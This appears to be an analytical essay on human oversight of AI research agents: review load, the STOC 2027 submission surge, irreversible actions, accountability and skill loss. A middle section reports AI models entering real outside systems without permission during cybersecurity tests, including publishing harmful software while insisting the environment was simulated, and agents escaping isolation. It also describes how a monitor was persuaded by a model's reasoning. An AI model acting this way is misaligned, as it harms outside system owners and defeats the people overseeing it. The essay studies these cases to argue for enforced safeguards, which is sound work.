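Agents differ in how well they choose what to flag. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The difference in review presumably came from how well each system's warnings pointed to its errors.

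A weak agent may not ask questions at all. In the experiment where Emami and colleagues forced an agent to ask before every action, they also tried just letting it ask and encouraging it to. It asked one question across ten research tasks. When it lacked a critical resource, it usually made an assumption and carried on. The model was small. Claude Code asks more questions on hard tasks, which suggests that stronger models do better, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

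SmartPause, which Liu and colleagues designed, has another weakness, because it adapts to the researcher's past decisions. If a researcher approves a stage out of habit, as Claude Code's users seem to, SmartPause will treat the approval as evidence that the stage is safe and stop pausing there, so automation bias would set its threshold.

A random audit can guard against both problems. The team sends the reviewer a few of the steps that the agent marked as certain, mixed in with the uncertain ones. If 5% of the certain plans turn out to be wrong, the agent should pause more often, because the break-even rate is 2.8%. Planting a few known errors would also show whether the reviewer is still reading, much as Anthropic's dangerous commands did. Both checks take some attention, but they let the team measure *p* and *d* instead of guessing them.

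### A conference with twice as many papers

A whole field can run short of reviewers too. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The public list for STOC 2027 shows 1,665.

The programme committee had expected some of this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, after two related conferences had grown by 50% and 66%. It attributes the problem to AI tools that let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee has 99 members, so papers per member have risen from about eight to about 17. Agents have reduced the effort of writing a paper far more than the effort a person needs to read one carefully.

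The committee responded with experimental rules. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names and make their papers public, and authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the work.

The video moves some of the work of checking from the reviewers to the authors. Recording it is easy only for someone who understands the paper. Watching all 1,665 would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member, but reviewers don't have to watch any. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* even permit them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. In terms of the rule, the committee has accepted a higher *f*, since some good papers come with bad talks, in return for a lower *c*.

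*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, supports the friction but warns that the videos could disadvantage people who aren't native English speakers and reinforce unconscious bias. The five-paper limit might also hurt students whose adviser writes many papers. It is too early to say whether the rules have helped. Submissions doubled despite the rules, but might have grown even more without them.

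Hiring committees have the same difficulty, since they can now learn less about a candidate from a long list of publications. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports a proposal by a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Committees would then spend their limited time examining a few papers properly instead of counting many. Fortnow adds that recommendation letters, which might once have shown who did the work, now often seem to be written by AI.

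## Which actions should need human permission however good the agent is?

Comparing average losses with the time and effort of review makes sense for mistakes a project can recover from, such as a wasted training run. It works less well when one mistake could end the project, or when people who never agreed to the risk would bear the loss. A surgeon with a perfect record still needs the patient's consent, because the decision belongs to the patient. Some of an agent's actions likewise need permission, however low its error rate.

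### What a rerun can't undo

An agent that misreads a dataset can analyse it again. Other actions have effects that no rerun reverses:

| Action | What can't be restored | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Using up a sample | The material | The team that owns it |
| Running dangerous equipment or reactions | People's health, or the equipment | Whoever is responsible for the laboratory's safety |
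| Acting on a system outside the project | The owner's data and security | The system's owner |
| Sharing private data | Confidentiality | The people it describes, or whoever guards it for them |
| Publishing | The secrecy of a dangerous result, or the trust of readers who relied on a false one | The authors and the journal |

The person running the agent doesn't always have the authority to give permission. A researcher can let an agent use up her own samples, but she can't authorise it to enter another company's computers.

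Even experienced human scientists need a committee's approval for experiments on people or animals, or with hazardous biological material. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* cites evidence that the quality of these reviews varies between and within institutions, so approval doesn't guarantee a good decision.

Irreversible actions seem rare enough for people to consider each one. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions that Anthropic found, the 13,679 tool calls made by the agent that studied copper-zinc catalysts would have led to about 109 permission requests in two weeks, or eight a day. The actual number of irreversible actions was probably lower because the agent worked with simulations. A team can make fewer actions irreversible by backing up data before an agent edits it, or by setting aside half of a sample.

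In a laboratory, a person can often approve a type of action once instead of approving each action. *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that ordinary laboratory safety rules assume someone is there to step in at critical moments, but no one is there when a robot works overnight. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that simulates each run beforehand and rejects it if a container would overflow, a robot arm would hit something or two chemicals would react dangerously. *PUDA* (2026) lets an agent combine predefined commands but not rewrite the code that controls the instruments. A laboratory can also require approval before the agent moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or consumes a sample.

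In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that submitted its own measurement jobs, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants, all within limits people had set for the whole campaign. An agent can therefore make routine use of a plentiful chemical under a general permission, but it should need separate permission to use the last of a rare sample.

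Publishing is different because a result can be dangerous even if it is correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. Review for correctness, novelty and usefulness would not have stopped their release, so Gusev and Bernal Neira want a separate check on whether a result should be produced or released. They see little need for restraint in pure mathematics, where a correct result rarely does harm.

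Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, agree that people should decide whether to publish results that could be used for good or harm. They also suggest requiring specific human permission before an agent shares any data, because the agent might disclose confidential records to get help from another system. They acknowledge that this would limit the agent's ability to do research alone.

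### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, and each run included 10 to 34 hours of active work.

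In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, piece by piece and without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise it as real. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

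The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a copy of the whole internet. It stopped as soon as it realised it was wrong, but it usually continued when researchers replayed the episode.

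In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now also blames recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

Better models reduce this risk but haven't eliminated it. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. These rates may overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the situation was fake. Even so, the results give little reason to let an agent decide whether an outside system is a legitimate target.

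### Would permission have prevented the harm?

Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is very likely true, but the people running the tests thought the tests were isolated. Someone therefore has to test the isolation before each run, preferably someone who didn't set it up.

Isolation can also fail because agents break out of it. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how agents in OpenAI's security tests did so in July 2026. Independent investigators found that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

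Some work can't be isolated, because an agent that has to search the literature or order materials needs internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that isolation takes a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure every new capability.

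A limit on access is more flexible. The team lists the systems an agent may contact, and software outside the agent's control blocks the rest. In the four incidents, the instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Clear instructions might have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. But Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to continue, so an enforced list would have been safer than written instructions. An enforced list, like the limits set before a rover's drive, works even when the machine misjudges its situation.

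A rule suggested by Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who develops AI systems for laboratories, has the same weakness. In an interview with the biotechnology magazine GEN, he recommends telling agents that "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval". This is a sensible default, but an agent that thinks an outside company is part of its exercise may not realise it needs to ask.

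Requiring approval for each step would probably have helped less than limiting access. People stop reading requests when there are too many, and these runs lasted for hours. The reviewers would also have started from the same false premise as the models, and a request to break into a computer looks normal in a simulated hacking exercise.

Anthropic's automatic monitors had similar trouble. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. This may be because auto mode's instructions tell it to allow exercises of this kind. Another monitor, which examines records afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. With the reasoning visible, the monitor too had accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

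If people are persuaded in the same way, a request for permission should state what the action will affect before giving the agent's justification. Asking permission would help most when an action reaches outside the project. If software had stopped the agent's first attempt to contact an unlisted system and asked a person whether to allow it, the request would have revealed the mistake, because the agent was supposed to have no internet access.

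### What 17 scientists want to keep

Scientists also care about more than avoiding errors. In November 2026, Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reported on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many were keen to hand over time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and doing repetitive administration. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

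Ai2, a research institute that builds AI tools for scientists, identified five dimensions of trust in the interviews:

- **Validation:** whether researchers can check the result.
- **Privacy:** whether sensitive information stays protected.
- **Objectivity:** whether they can recognise bias, such as a search that finds only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.
- **Accountability:** who verifies the findings and stands behind them.
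- **Transparency:** whether they can see how the agent reached its answer.

An agent could analyse medical records perfectly and still have opened files the researcher had no right to show it. Several participants checked AI-generated answers against the original publications instead of trusting summaries. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how the agents operate and how to evaluate them.

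Participants in another study, *From Overload to Insights* (2026), had similar wishes. They were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. They could also inspect and change its plan before it started.

These preferences don't show that human control improves results. Ai2 recruited its 17 participants through a network from its earlier survey work, so they may be unusually interested in the subject. People may also want a control and then use it badly, as Claude Code's users did when they approved nearly everything. But preferences matter more for privacy and accountability than for accuracy, because the first two depend partly on what people will accept.

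### Who answers for the work

One reason to keep people involved is that someone has to answer for a finding. Resnik and colleagues list three conditions for being responsible for an outcome: control over it, a duty concerning it, and the capacity to be held morally or legally responsible. Being accountable also requires being able to explain one's part and be rewarded or punished for it. They argue that current AI systems, however accurate, can't meet these conditions because the systems lack moral agency.

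In one example, an AI study of how much weight a roof can bear leaves out heavy snow. If the roof collapses and kills 50 people, the blame may fall on the people who oversaw the study, the system's developers or the company that sold it, but not on the AI. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) adds that human scientists are under pressure to explain their work honestly because their reputations and careers are at stake, while an agent faces no consequences for an unreliable explanation.

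Naming a responsible person may not be enough. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026) argues that people who can't check an agent's results aren't fully responsible for them either, which could leave nobody fully responsible. It suggests that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to answer for the agent's contributions. This would help only if the guarantor had the skill, time and records to check the work.

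None of this requires a person to review every step. The head of a laboratory is already responsible for experiments she didn't watch. She chooses the question, sets limits and examines the evidence before publication. Cong likewise wants people to set the objectives and constraints and interpret the results, while the agent carries out the experiment. But he also wants people to remain in the lead throughout.

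Resnik and colleagues ask for human review at different phases of research. Their conditions for responsibility seem to require less, provided a person can stop the agent and trace its work afterwards. The exception is an action that can't be undone. A review at the end can correct a faulty analysis, but it comes too late to protect a patient's records or an outside company's computers.

### Skills that people stop using

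Scientists may also lose skills that they hand over to agents. Hosseini and colleagues worry most about critical reasoning, clear communication and imagination, and about the entry-level work through which students learn to do research. If scientists lose these skills, they will become worse at checking agents. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* suggests that we may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread and their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do.

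The evidence that this is already happening is limited. Resnik and colleagues cite several studies in which people who used generative AI more showed weaker critical thinking, but we can't tell from a correlation which caused the other. People have also lost skills before, such as using a slide rule, without much harm.

Even if the danger is serious, approving an agent's steps is a poor way to keep a skill, because someone who clicks "approve" on a statistical analysis doesn't practise doing one. Hosseini and colleagues propose leaving some entry-level work only partly automated, such as experiments on how proteins interact, so that students learn by doing it. One biologist in Ai2's interviews limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. A laboratory could limit automation on training projects and still let agents work uninterrupted on the rest.

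### Whose purposes science serves

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) rejects the idea of a human in the loop. He describes science as an activity that people conceive, conduct and evaluate, and that serves human interests. In his view, asking people to verify the work of autonomous machines makes people an add-on to their own enterprise. He instead proposes "AI in the loop", in which AI checks and strengthens research that people do.

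Part of his case depends on performance. He argues that autonomous tools produce a lot of poor or irrelevant work and that claims of savings leave out the cost of checking it. Both problems could shrink as agents improve. His point about purpose would remain, but people can decide what research is for without doing it themselves. If a patient group wants a treatment for a disease, an agent that finds one serves a human purpose.

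Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly distinguish keeping up with agents from controlling them. They gave groups of agents a scope but no scientific ideas, and within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in several months. They point out that no chess player can follow what a chess program does, but people still decide what chess programs are for. In their own experiment, however, the agents chose the problems. They warn that if whole fields worked this way, the agents and the few organisations that run them would set the direction of research without anyone having decided that they should.
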